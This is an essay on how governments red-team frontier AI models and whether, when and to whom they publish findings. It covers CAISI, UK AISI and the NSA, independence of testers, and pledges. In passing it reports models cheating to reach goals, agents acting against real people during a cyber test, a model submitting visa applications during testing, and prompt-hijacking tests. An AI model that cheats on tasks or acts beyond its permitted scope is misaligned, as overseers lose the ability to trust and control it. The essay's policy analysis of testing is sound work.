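If testers discover that a new model will write working attacks on hospital software when the request looks like a routine repair job, at least seven kinds of reader could act on the finding.

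| Reader | What they could do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Repair the safeguard or delay the launch | The exact requests, settings and success rate |
| Other developers | Check their own models for the same weakness | The type of attack |
| Government agencies | Warn hospitals and get the software patched | Which software is at risk, and how soon |
| Legislators | Question officials, or change the law or the budget | How serious the weakness is and who decided what |
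| Allied governments | Warn their own hospitals and repeat the test | Nearly as much as the developer |
| Outside researchers | Look for mistakes in the test and study better defences | The method and the number of attempts |
| The public | Choose another product or press for changes | Which model it is and whether the developer has repaired it |

The developer needs the attack itself, and so does an ally that wants to repeat the test. Other recipients can act on much less information. For example, the company that makes the hospital software has to know which of its products is at risk, but not the prompt that got the model to attack it.

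### The arguments for secrecy

A detailed finding can guide attackers. Criminals may use even a bare score to judge which model is worth the effort, and a rival state may use it to judge how advanced American models are. The cyber benchmark is classified under Executive Order 14409. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the order doesn't require the government to publish the wider testing framework either.

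Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers can train on the questions. CAISI therefore keeps some tests private, including a set of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks.

Companies may also share less if they expect the results to be published. Findings from an unreleased model tested with its safeguards off could embarrass its developer, and under a voluntary agreement the developer can stop providing access.

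The first two arguments justify less secrecy than they may seem to, because working attacks and test questions can stay private while the results are published. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open model, disclosed that the model answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did, without printing the questions. It also described a private hijacking test in enough detail for a specialist to judge it: four harmful tasks, three places to hide the instructions, and the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. The worry about companies is harder to dismiss while testing is voluntary, although developers already publish some findings that reflect badly on them.

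### The arguments for publication

Outsiders can catch errors only in what they can read. The GLM-5.2 report put GLM-5.2's score at 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on part of the Chrome browser. Later the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put GLM-5.2's score at 24%. The gap is more than twice the margin, so the test set-up had probably changed. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions, but any reader can notice it and ask about it. A mistake in the NSA's classified benchmark could go unnoticed for much longer.

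Readers can also calculate how uncertain a result is. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Buyers could use results to compare products, but only if testers report on each product separately. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) named all four chatbots from the GAO's covert tests, but a school choosing between them would learn only that it should be wary of them all.

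Publication also lets people judge the officials. ABC News noted in its report on the American centre that the US government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. A Semafor column made a similar comparison with drug approval, but concluded that the government had little to hide yet, because AI testing is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. That may well be true, and it would also explain why officials don't want outsiders to hold them to their first attempt at rules. But criticism is most useful when methods are immature. The car comparison is also flawed, because AI test results could help someone attack a system, while nobody can use crash data to make someone else's car crash.

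### Delays, summaries and secret annexes

Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately and give the maker a set period to fix it, often 90 days, before they publish. Without a deadline, the maker might never fix it. This approach is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how to fully prevent agents from following hidden instructions. If testers had to wait for a complete fix, they could never publish that finding. They could instead describe the type of weakness at the deadline and hold back working attacks for longer.

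Buyers lose most of the benefit when test results are published long after a model's launch. OpenAI launched GPT-6 so soon after GPT-5.6 that a report published 90 days after GPT-5.6's launch would have described a model customers were already replacing. Researchers could still use the report to check the method, and legislators could still use it to see what officials had known at the time.

Summaries can be published sooner than results for each model. In their report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave only average results for the best American models, which reached step 28.5 of the 32-step network attack, against step 17 for Kimi K3. The averages show defenders the size of the gap without ranking the American models, so no American company can complain that a rival did better. But they don't help a bank choose between two of those models.

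A government could also publish a short report and put the details in a confidential annex for the developer, allies and cleared legislators. Outsiders would then have to trust that the report fairly summarises the annex. The GAO or the staff of a congressional committee could compare the two and say publicly whether it does. The comparison would take time and cleared staff, but it wouldn't reveal any attacks. This arrangement seems the best of these options for the most dangerous findings.

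### The American publication halt

The American centre had always published selectively. Under President Biden, it used the NIST website to announce a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but its fullest public reports were on Chinese models.

On 5 May the centre announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *'It feels like early COVID'*, Gold's August report for CNN, says the centre deleted the announcement a few days later at the request of the White House, which said it would conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign. Gold's sources also said that the White House told the centre to stop communicating with the public, and that even meetings with other agencies were not allowed.

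News of a wider halt came on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. According to the report, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The centre would keep testing and sharing its results inside the government. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did.

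These reasons justify a short pause better than an open-ended one. Agencies needed time to settle which results belonged in the new classified process. But that process covers only hacking, so it doesn't explain withholding results on biology or chemistry. The risk of misuse is a good reason to leave out details, as the centre already did.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. But he also praised the NSA's expertise, conceded that adversaries might steal American technology, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves the decision with the officials who had ordered the halt.

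In August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. He asked about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and why it had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The second complaint seems justified. The centre's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek raised censorship as a concern, but the GLM-5.2 report covers only general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards. Under the president's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to look for such bias.

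By the time Khanna wrote, the centre was publishing again on other aspects of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but quotes a company valuation from 17 July, so it must have appeared at least five weeks after news of the halt. It includes scores for three named American models, including Mythos Preview, though only for comparison. The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July, four days before the developer's deadline for letting anyone download the model. It warned that safeguards hadn't stopped the model from attempting attacks. Publishing before the deadline gave defenders a little time to use the warning.

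Since then, Scale AI has published DualChem, a chemistry test it made with the centre. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. It announced this in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. The centre still publishes methods and has published on Chinese models since the halt. It seems to have stopped reporting on censorship and publishing any reports devoted to leading American models. Such reports on American models were rare before June, so the public may have lost less than the headlines suggested. But the halt came just as the new agreements gave the centre access to three more developers, so it would have had more to report. The White House did not answer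 the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### What Britain and the developers publish

UK AISI publishes results on named American models, as it did with the Zero Energy hacking test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July the institute published research showing that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. The paper also credits the institute with world-leading technical credibility.

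AISI also writes for defenders. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its warning that they have "a short window to prepare" before open models catch up with today's best hackers. AISI discloses its own failures too, and its publications list includes an incident report on the agents that acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. Admitting such failures makes a testing office easier to believe when it reports that a test went well.

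The British institute does not publish all its results. It gave no attack success rates for its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and it seems more willing to publish what a model can do than how easily someone can get past the safeguards. Withholding bypass results is probably sensible while a bypass still works, but buyers need both kinds of result.

Developers publish some of the testers' findings in system cards, the reports they write and release with new models to describe the models' abilities, risks and safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities identified by UK AISI and none by CAISI.

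CAISI may still have found weaknesses, and officials could have classified them or asked the companies to leave them out. But both companies described CAISI's attacks in detail in 2025, so its absence from the 2026 system cards suggests that it had become less important, or at least much less public about its work. System cards are a poor substitute for a tester's own report, because the developer chooses what to include and how to describe it. They do suggest, though, that companies will tolerate some embarrassing findings becoming public, especially once they have fixed the weakness.

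### The restriction on Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national. The order took both models off the market for everyone, presumably because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

The bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). That company seems to have been Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also develops its own models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.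 The new classified tests couldn't have influenced the decision, because the order behind them was only ten days old.

The government had its own results. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, who led the centre, on what the model could do. But the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer describes as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

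A finding changed a release, but it appears to have come from a private company and to have reached a minister who doesn't run the tests. A real loophole is worth closing, whoever finds it, and Anthropic did strengthen the models' security before they returned. But when a company has commercial interests in the outcome, a government tester ought to check its claims first.

Gold reported that Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and not grounded in technical facts. Outsiders can't settle the argument, because neither Amazon's evidence nor CAISI's results are public. Even a two-page summary, published after the fix, would have shown whether the loophole gave attackers much they couldn't get from other models.

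### GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the administration asked it to limit the model initially to approved organisations. The request became public on 25 June, and Stratfor's *U.S.: Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) called it pre-emptive. OpenAI complained that this approach was not sustainable. It made the model generally available two weeks later.

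No public evidence shows that a particular test result prompted or ended the request. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving the model. The NSA may have had classified results, and UK AISI had found vulnerabilities that OpenAI later listed, but nobody has connected either with the decision. After what had happened to Fable two weeks earlier, officials may simply have wanted more time.

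Later results also make it doubtful that measured hacking ability was decisive. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol against Zero Energy, and OpenAI still launched it in September. There could be good reasons for treating the stronger model more leniently, since its safeguards may have been better and software makers had had more time to patch flaws. The government hasn't published any reasoning that would let outsiders check this.

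The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models". They sent their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), to six officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, which suggests that it wasn't obvious who was in charge.

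### The undisclosed measures of August 2026

The day after the senators' letter, White House staff met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to go through the new testing framework. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) linked the talks to recent incidents in which models had seemingly gone rogue. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the two sides were working on secret safety measures. These may just be the framework itself. A second version of the story, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026), refers to a new process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, and says many of its details are still confidential.

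*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping test results secret, because a rule about when to submit a model and who may handle it doesn't tell an attacker how to break anything. Companies also can't follow a rule they haven't seen. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer that wasn't at the meeting might learn of a requirement only after its larger rivals had met it.

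Nobody seems to have publicly linked the August measures to a test result or a delayed launch. However, if VandeHei's later, disputed report is right, officials do sometimes stop a release.

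## Who the testers answer to

No tester is independent of everyone. Whoever pays the staff, appoints the director, supplies the models or decides who reads the reports may be able to influence what the testers find or disclose. An office can be independent of the companies it tests and still depend on a minister who wants to avoid bad news before an election.

### Four kinds of independence

| Independence from | How it can fail | A practical check |
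|---|---|---|
| The developer | Testers soften a report because the company can end their access or may employ them next year | Publish a log of every model the testers asked for, what they received and when |
| Elected officials | Officials delay, rewrite or bury an embarrassing finding | Give a dated copy of each report to the legislature's auditor before ministers see it |
| Agencies that want to use the models | Testers overlook a danger in a model their colleagues want, or exaggerate one to get hold of the model | Keep buyers and users out of the test, and have a second laboratory repeat it |
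| The testers' own earlier judgements | Testers who passed a model defend that result | Have a new team retest some of the models that passed, using the latest attacks |

Most of these checks are cheap, but none catches everything. For example, an auditor with a copy of the original report would be able to spot later changes to it, but not something the tester left out to avoid trouble.

Protecting one kind of independence can weaken another. Testers who take no money from developers usually depend on government funding. A director with a ten-year term is harder for politicians to pressure, but by the eighth year will have an interest in defending many earlier reports.

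### Team B

In the 1970s a board of outside advisers to the US president believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that outsiders analyse the same secret evidence the agencies had used. William Colby, the CIA's director, persuaded the board to study the agencies' next estimate first. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the exercise in 1976, and the outsiders became known as Team B.

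The B Team consisted of three teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. Members of the board that had called the estimates too low helped choose who served on them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the technical teams had a real exchange with the government's analysts and made a constructive contribution. It also found that the team on Soviet objectives reflected only one part of the range of expert opinion, so its makeup had "predetermined" the outcome. That team also spent much of its time attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to the new one.

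The agencies made mistakes too. They sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous, articulate outsiders, and they loosely supervised the team on objectives. Somebody also leaked garbled, one-sided accounts to the press.

People still disagree about the value of the Team B exercise. Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement attached to the committee's report, called it little more than "camouflage for a political effort" to make the official estimate bleaker. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing real faults, such as the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. According to the Wikipedia article *Team B*, the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff concluded that virtually all of the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong".

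The committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union, so its objection to how Team B's members were chosen would hold even if Team B was correct. It also called outside review legitimate and wanted more of it, from panels with a wider range of views. The episode therefore supports only the narrow lesson that officials learn little from a review when they choose the reviewers for their known opinions.

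The three teams' different results suggest that AI testing is most at risk where it relies on judgement. Who sits on the panel matters much more when deciding whether a 12% chance of helping a terrorist is acceptable than when establishing whether a model broke into a simulated network, which is a technical question that a hostile reviewer can check by repeating the test.

Two of the committee's recommendations would suit an AI testing office well. It said policymakers should "define the questions, not the answers". It also said analysts should point out in new estimates any finding that shows an earlier one was false, which is a simple way to stop them from quietly defending their past work.

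### The aviation red team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight agents travelled to airports and tried to get dummy bombs and weapons past security. Local FAA offices also ran tests, but to be fair to the airlines, they had to put the dummy bomb in an uncluttered bag where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid its bombs among other things, as a terrorist would.

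Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, told the commission investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001 that at airports where a local office reported catching 90% of test objects, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) red team would find that about 10% were caught. Dzakovic, who had led some of the red team's missions, said that the FAA deliberately ignored the team's warnings, ordered agents not to write up some findings and kept them from retesting the worst airports.

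Investigators accepted part of this. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) confirmed that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but found no evidence that managers had suppressed the results. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, told the president that this finding appeared reasonable, but also that the FAA had "grossly mismanaged" the team, which created a danger to the public.

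Much of the mismanagement was a failure to share information. The red team reported to FAA headquarters, which sent summaries to the local offices responsible for getting problems fixed. Headquarters also wrote to airlines demanding corrections, but it did not routinely show those letters to the local offices or the red team, and it did not track whether the airlines fixed anything. In Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed all 31 dummy bombs. An FAA manager then used X-ray pictures of the bags to train them, but nobody told the red team, and seven years later Dzakovic still believed the FAA had done nothing.

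The FAA also considered the red team's findings unsuitable as grounds for fines, because the team's methods went beyond the standard tests that screening companies knew about. This meant that the red team's tests had less legal force than the standard ones, even though they were more realistic. AI regulators could have the same problem if they can penalise a company only for failing a test that it knew about in advance.

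Dzakovic's claim that advance warnings improved airports' test results is still hard to settle. In August 1999 the red team's manager told agents to notify FAA officials before testing explosives scanners. The manager said this was to save money, because agents kept arriving to find the scanners out of service. Dzakovic said that the next two airports he tested passed every time, and that results fell again when he stopped giving notice. The inspector general found that failure rates were slightly higher after August 1999 than before, and concluded that the warnings had made no appreciable difference. But if Dzakovic stopped giving notice after two airports, some of the later tests were unannounced, so comparing results before and after August 1999 cannot show the warnings' effect.

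Dzakovic also rejected the wider investigation, saying that the inspector general had left out evidence and had not interviewed many of his witnesses. The inspector general and the FAA were both part of the Transportation Department. An investigator from another department would have been easier to believe, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

The record shows that a red team can be skilled, realistic and free to report what it finds, and still change very little if nobody has to check that the problems were fixed. It does not establish a cover-up, or that better follow-up would have stopped the hijackers. The inspector general's recommendations included written procedures for acting on test results and a reliable way to tell testers what had happened, and the FAA's successor in airport security accepted both.

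### Leadership changes at the American centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was gone within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork.

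A director's recent work for two of the companies the centre tests is a reasonable cause for concern, but the Post's account mentions only Anthropic, which was then in an open dispute with the administration. If the concern had been conflicts of interest in general, the director's years at OpenAI should also have mattered. Officials could have found both employers on a CV before offering the job.

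The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. The appointment may always have been temporary, as a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the Commerce Department had no permanent successor ready. It said it expected to announce one within weeks, but in November the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still acting as director.

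On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

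According to a senior Commerce official cited in the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months before October, at about the time Burns left. This makes October look less like a sudden takeover. It also means the White House may already have been helping to run the centre during the June halt on publishing model reviews, which Cairncross reportedly helped to order.

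Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting is probably worse for accountability than a formal transfer would be, because Commerce and the White House can each say that the other was in charge. After a transfer, Congress would at least know whom to question about a missing report.

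### Political control or greater influence?

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

There is a reasonable case for greater influence, because a tester who finds a serious weakness has to reach someone who can act on it. The FAA's red team never managed this reliably. CAISI reportedly had only a marginal role in the discussions about delaying GPT-5.6. If its staff had worked for Cairncross, they might have been more directly involved.

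The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that the testers could already influence some decisions. President Trump directed the restriction in June, apparently before the centre's results had much influence. Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington to show that the problem was under control. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes not good enough, and that Anthropic had to make more before the models returned on 1 July.

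Anthropic described the centre's opinion very differently. It said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). Both accounts could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were good in general but still wanted one loophole closed. But the centre published nothing, so an unnamed official and the company being tested could each cite the centre's authority for their own version.

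The public record contains stronger evidence of political control than of the promised benefits. The White House reportedly removed a director because of the director's former employer, and officials there stopped the centre from publishing reviews. The benefits have not appeared. In November the centre's budget was still $10 million, and it had no permanent head. None of this shows that anyone changed a test result, and the testing staff may be as careful as before.

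Closer ties to the White House could also give the testers more influence and the White House more control over them. Suppose the centre finds that a new model gives useful help with a nerve agent, two days before the president is due to praise the model's developer at a public event. A tester who reports to the White House can get the event cancelled that afternoon, but the official with the power to cancel it could instead ask the tester to check the result again and report back next week, after the event.

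The new Super Intelligence Force makes it harder to work out who is responsible. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members also include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no statutory authority. It can bring senior people together, but no law specifies what it must do with test results.

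### The NSA as rule-maker and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models pass it. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 80 and a new model completes 47. If a broken tool caused four of the failures, the correct score could be as high as 51 and the model should count as covered. The director has to consult three other officials before deciding, but none of them has to rerun the test.

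UK AISI's published accounts of its own cyber tests show that mistakes like this happen, but outsiders cannot spot them in a classified benchmark.

The NSA also has a reason to want a low threshold. Its deputy director has said that it wants access to all the models, and a lower threshold would open more of them to early access. That isn't evidence that the NSA has set the threshold too low, but nobody outside the government can check whether it has.

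There are good reasons to give the agency both jobs. Few other organisations have enough skilled hackers with security clearances, and the people who wrote a test usually know best what a strange score means. British universities also set and mark their own exams, but they bring in examiners from other universities to check the marking.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something similar. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for one government sponsor, to assess the models. The Federation of American Scientists suggests four candidates:

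- MITRE's national security centre
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. They already have secure buildings, specialist staff and Pentagon contracts, which would limit the extra cost. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services that outsiders have assessed.

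The proposal deals well with testers' dependence on developers, but less well with their dependence on the NSA. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. A laboratory that gets most of its income from the department might hesitate to tell the NSA that it had misjudged a model, just as private testers hesitate to criticise a client.

One remedy would be to have an Energy Department laboratory do some of the checks, since ten already belong to the TRAINS Taskforce. The second assessor should also write some of its own tasks, because only rerunning the NSA's benchmark could reveal a broken tool but not badly chosen questions. Leading developers release so few models each year that the second assessor could probably check every one the NSA judges.

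### Agencies that buy what they test

The Pentagon both buys from AI developers and evaluates their models. Early in 2026 its talks with Anthropic broke down over how it could use the company's AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after a Pentagon deadline for Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The US government normally reserves that label for foreign adversaries.

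Less than four months later, the NSA was helping to decide whether Anthropic's repairs to Fable 5 were good enough. No public evidence suggests that the earlier quarrel influenced its judgement, but a developer in that position can't easily tell whether an objection is technical or stems from the quarrel.

A customer's wishes can also make testers too lenient, especially when the president wants new models adopted quickly. An official who has promised a general a new model by spring won't welcome a report that the model leaks secrets when it reads a hostile email. A buyer may also want fewer refusals, but models score higher on safeguard tests when they refuse dangerous requests.

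Buyers should still test what they buy, because they know how they will use it and will suffer if it fails. The conflict arises when the same people also decide whether a model is safe for everybody else. Separate teams would help, as long as the testers finished their report before the buyers saw it and did not depend on the buyers for promotion.

### Access and careers

Developers grant access voluntarily, which gives them some power over their testers. A developer could respond to a harsh public report by withdrawing the early access that makes UK AISI's work valuable. The institute has security reasons for not publishing how often its attacks on safeguards succeed, but outsiders can't tell whether it also withholds the figures to stay on good terms with the companies.

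A public log of access would make this easier to judge. If a company supplied four models in a row with reduced safeguards and then refused to do so for the fifth, readers could ask why. The log would not have to describe any attack. It would also record when a government kept a model from a tester, as the US government briefly did with UK AISI in September.

Testers' career ties to developers are a less visible kind of dependence. Most people skilled at attacking frontier models have worked for a developer or could do so next. A former employee may go easy on old friends or be too hard on a company they left angrily, and a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften criticism of it.

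A ban on hiring from developers would leave a testing office with too few experts. A better rule would keep new staff away from their former employer's models for a year and make them sell any shares in companies they test. Even that would strain a small office. The UK institute's Head of Testing has a 24-month appointment, so someone from OpenAI would be barred from work on OpenAI's models for half of it. It is harder to keep a director away from particular tests, because the director sees every important result, but a deputy could sign off reports on the former employer's models.

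Rules for people who leave matter as much, since a tester can favour a future employer long before applying for the job. An office could require staff to disclose job talks with developers as soon as the talks begin, and then move those staff to other work. Long bans on joining a developer would be more effective but would discourage applicants, who already give up a lot of pay to work for the government.

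### A ministry and a legislature

UK AISI belongs to a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Ministers set its budget, changed its name and decided that it would not work on bias. Temporary appointments add to their influence, because the department can let a troublesome tester's contract expire. But the institute can bring a finding to a minister the same day, and its directors have been able to publish their warning to the prime minister. That freedom depends on custom and the present government's goodwill.

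The GAO works for Congress, so the executive branch cannot tell it to stop a study. Its covert chatbot tests needed no developer's permission, so developers had no special access to withdraw. It does depend on legislators, who choose many of its subjects. A senator who dislikes a company could request a study to try to embarrass it, though GAO investigators would still decide what the evidence showed.

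The GAO can't order anyone to fix anything. Before September 2001, Dzakovic, from the aviation red team, and a former colleague took their concerns to the GAO. Dzakovic said its staff were extremely concerned but explained that they had no authority to act. He later learned that the GAO had already published a long series of reports on the same weaknesses in airport security. The two men also went to members of Congress, who he said did nothing.

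UK AISI works with a developer's engineers, so it can learn far more about the developer's safeguards than the GAO can, but the GAO is better placed to inspect the testers. It could read the American centre's files each year, compare the original findings with what officials told Congress, and count how many weaknesses the developers had fixed. Britain's National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, could do the same for UK AISI.

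## Voluntary or compulsory testing

Even an independent red team can't test a model if the developer refuses access. In the United States and Britain, developers cooperate mostly because they have promised to. The European Union can fine a developer that refuses, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar powers. The arrangements range from promises to powers to stop a release, with agreements, reporting duties and compulsory tests in between. They differ most in what happens to a company that refuses.

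### Pledges

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to take four steps:

- adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't
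- bring in outsiders to assess the company
- have an independent committee of the board review progress

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

The commitment originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. A company could meet these deadlines by assigning three employees to a team, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing the timetable. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and "aim"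 to hold the board committee's meeting. The auditors are therefore due to be in place a month before the standards they might audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and might gain from stricter rules about who can do it, but the question is a good one. One company's auditor might spend a week reading policies while another's spends three months attacking its models, and both companies could report that they had hired an auditor.

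Londono (2026) takes a more sympathetic view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Londono sees the document as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open. So far the companies have agreed only to have audits. An industry standard could be valuable if they also wrote down what a good audit involves and rejected poor ones.

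A pledge also doesn't bind companies that don't sign it. Microsoft and Amazon both develop models, but neither is among the six signatories. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might bring a case against a signatory that advertised an audit it never held. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

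In 2023 several American developers made similar promises to the Biden administration, agreeing to have both insiders and outsiders red-team their models. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. Three years later, Congress has still not passed any.

In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft made a newer set of promises in Britain by accepting the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. The principles commit them to a "human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*), which a red team would struggle to test for.

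### Agreements and contracts

Developers' access agreements with the American centre and UK AISI are more useful than a general pledge because they set up a working relationship with a particular office, but they have little more legal force. The American memoranda of 2024 were not binding, and a developer that withholds its next model loses the testers' help and some goodwill.

Secrecy further weakens such arrangements, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to terms they can't read. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind Executive Order 14409, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that it "must be public".

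A purchase contract could have more force. For example, the Pentagon could agree to pay for a model only after its own red team had attacked a version with reduced safeguards. A developer that refused the test would not be paid. This could work well for companies that want government business, but it would not affect those that don't, and the version the Pentagon bought might differ from the one the public used.

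### Duties to report

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents in which their models misbehaved. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An Anthropic model had prompted this by submitting visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). But the force has no statutory authority, so it isn't clear what it could do to a company that didn't report an incident.

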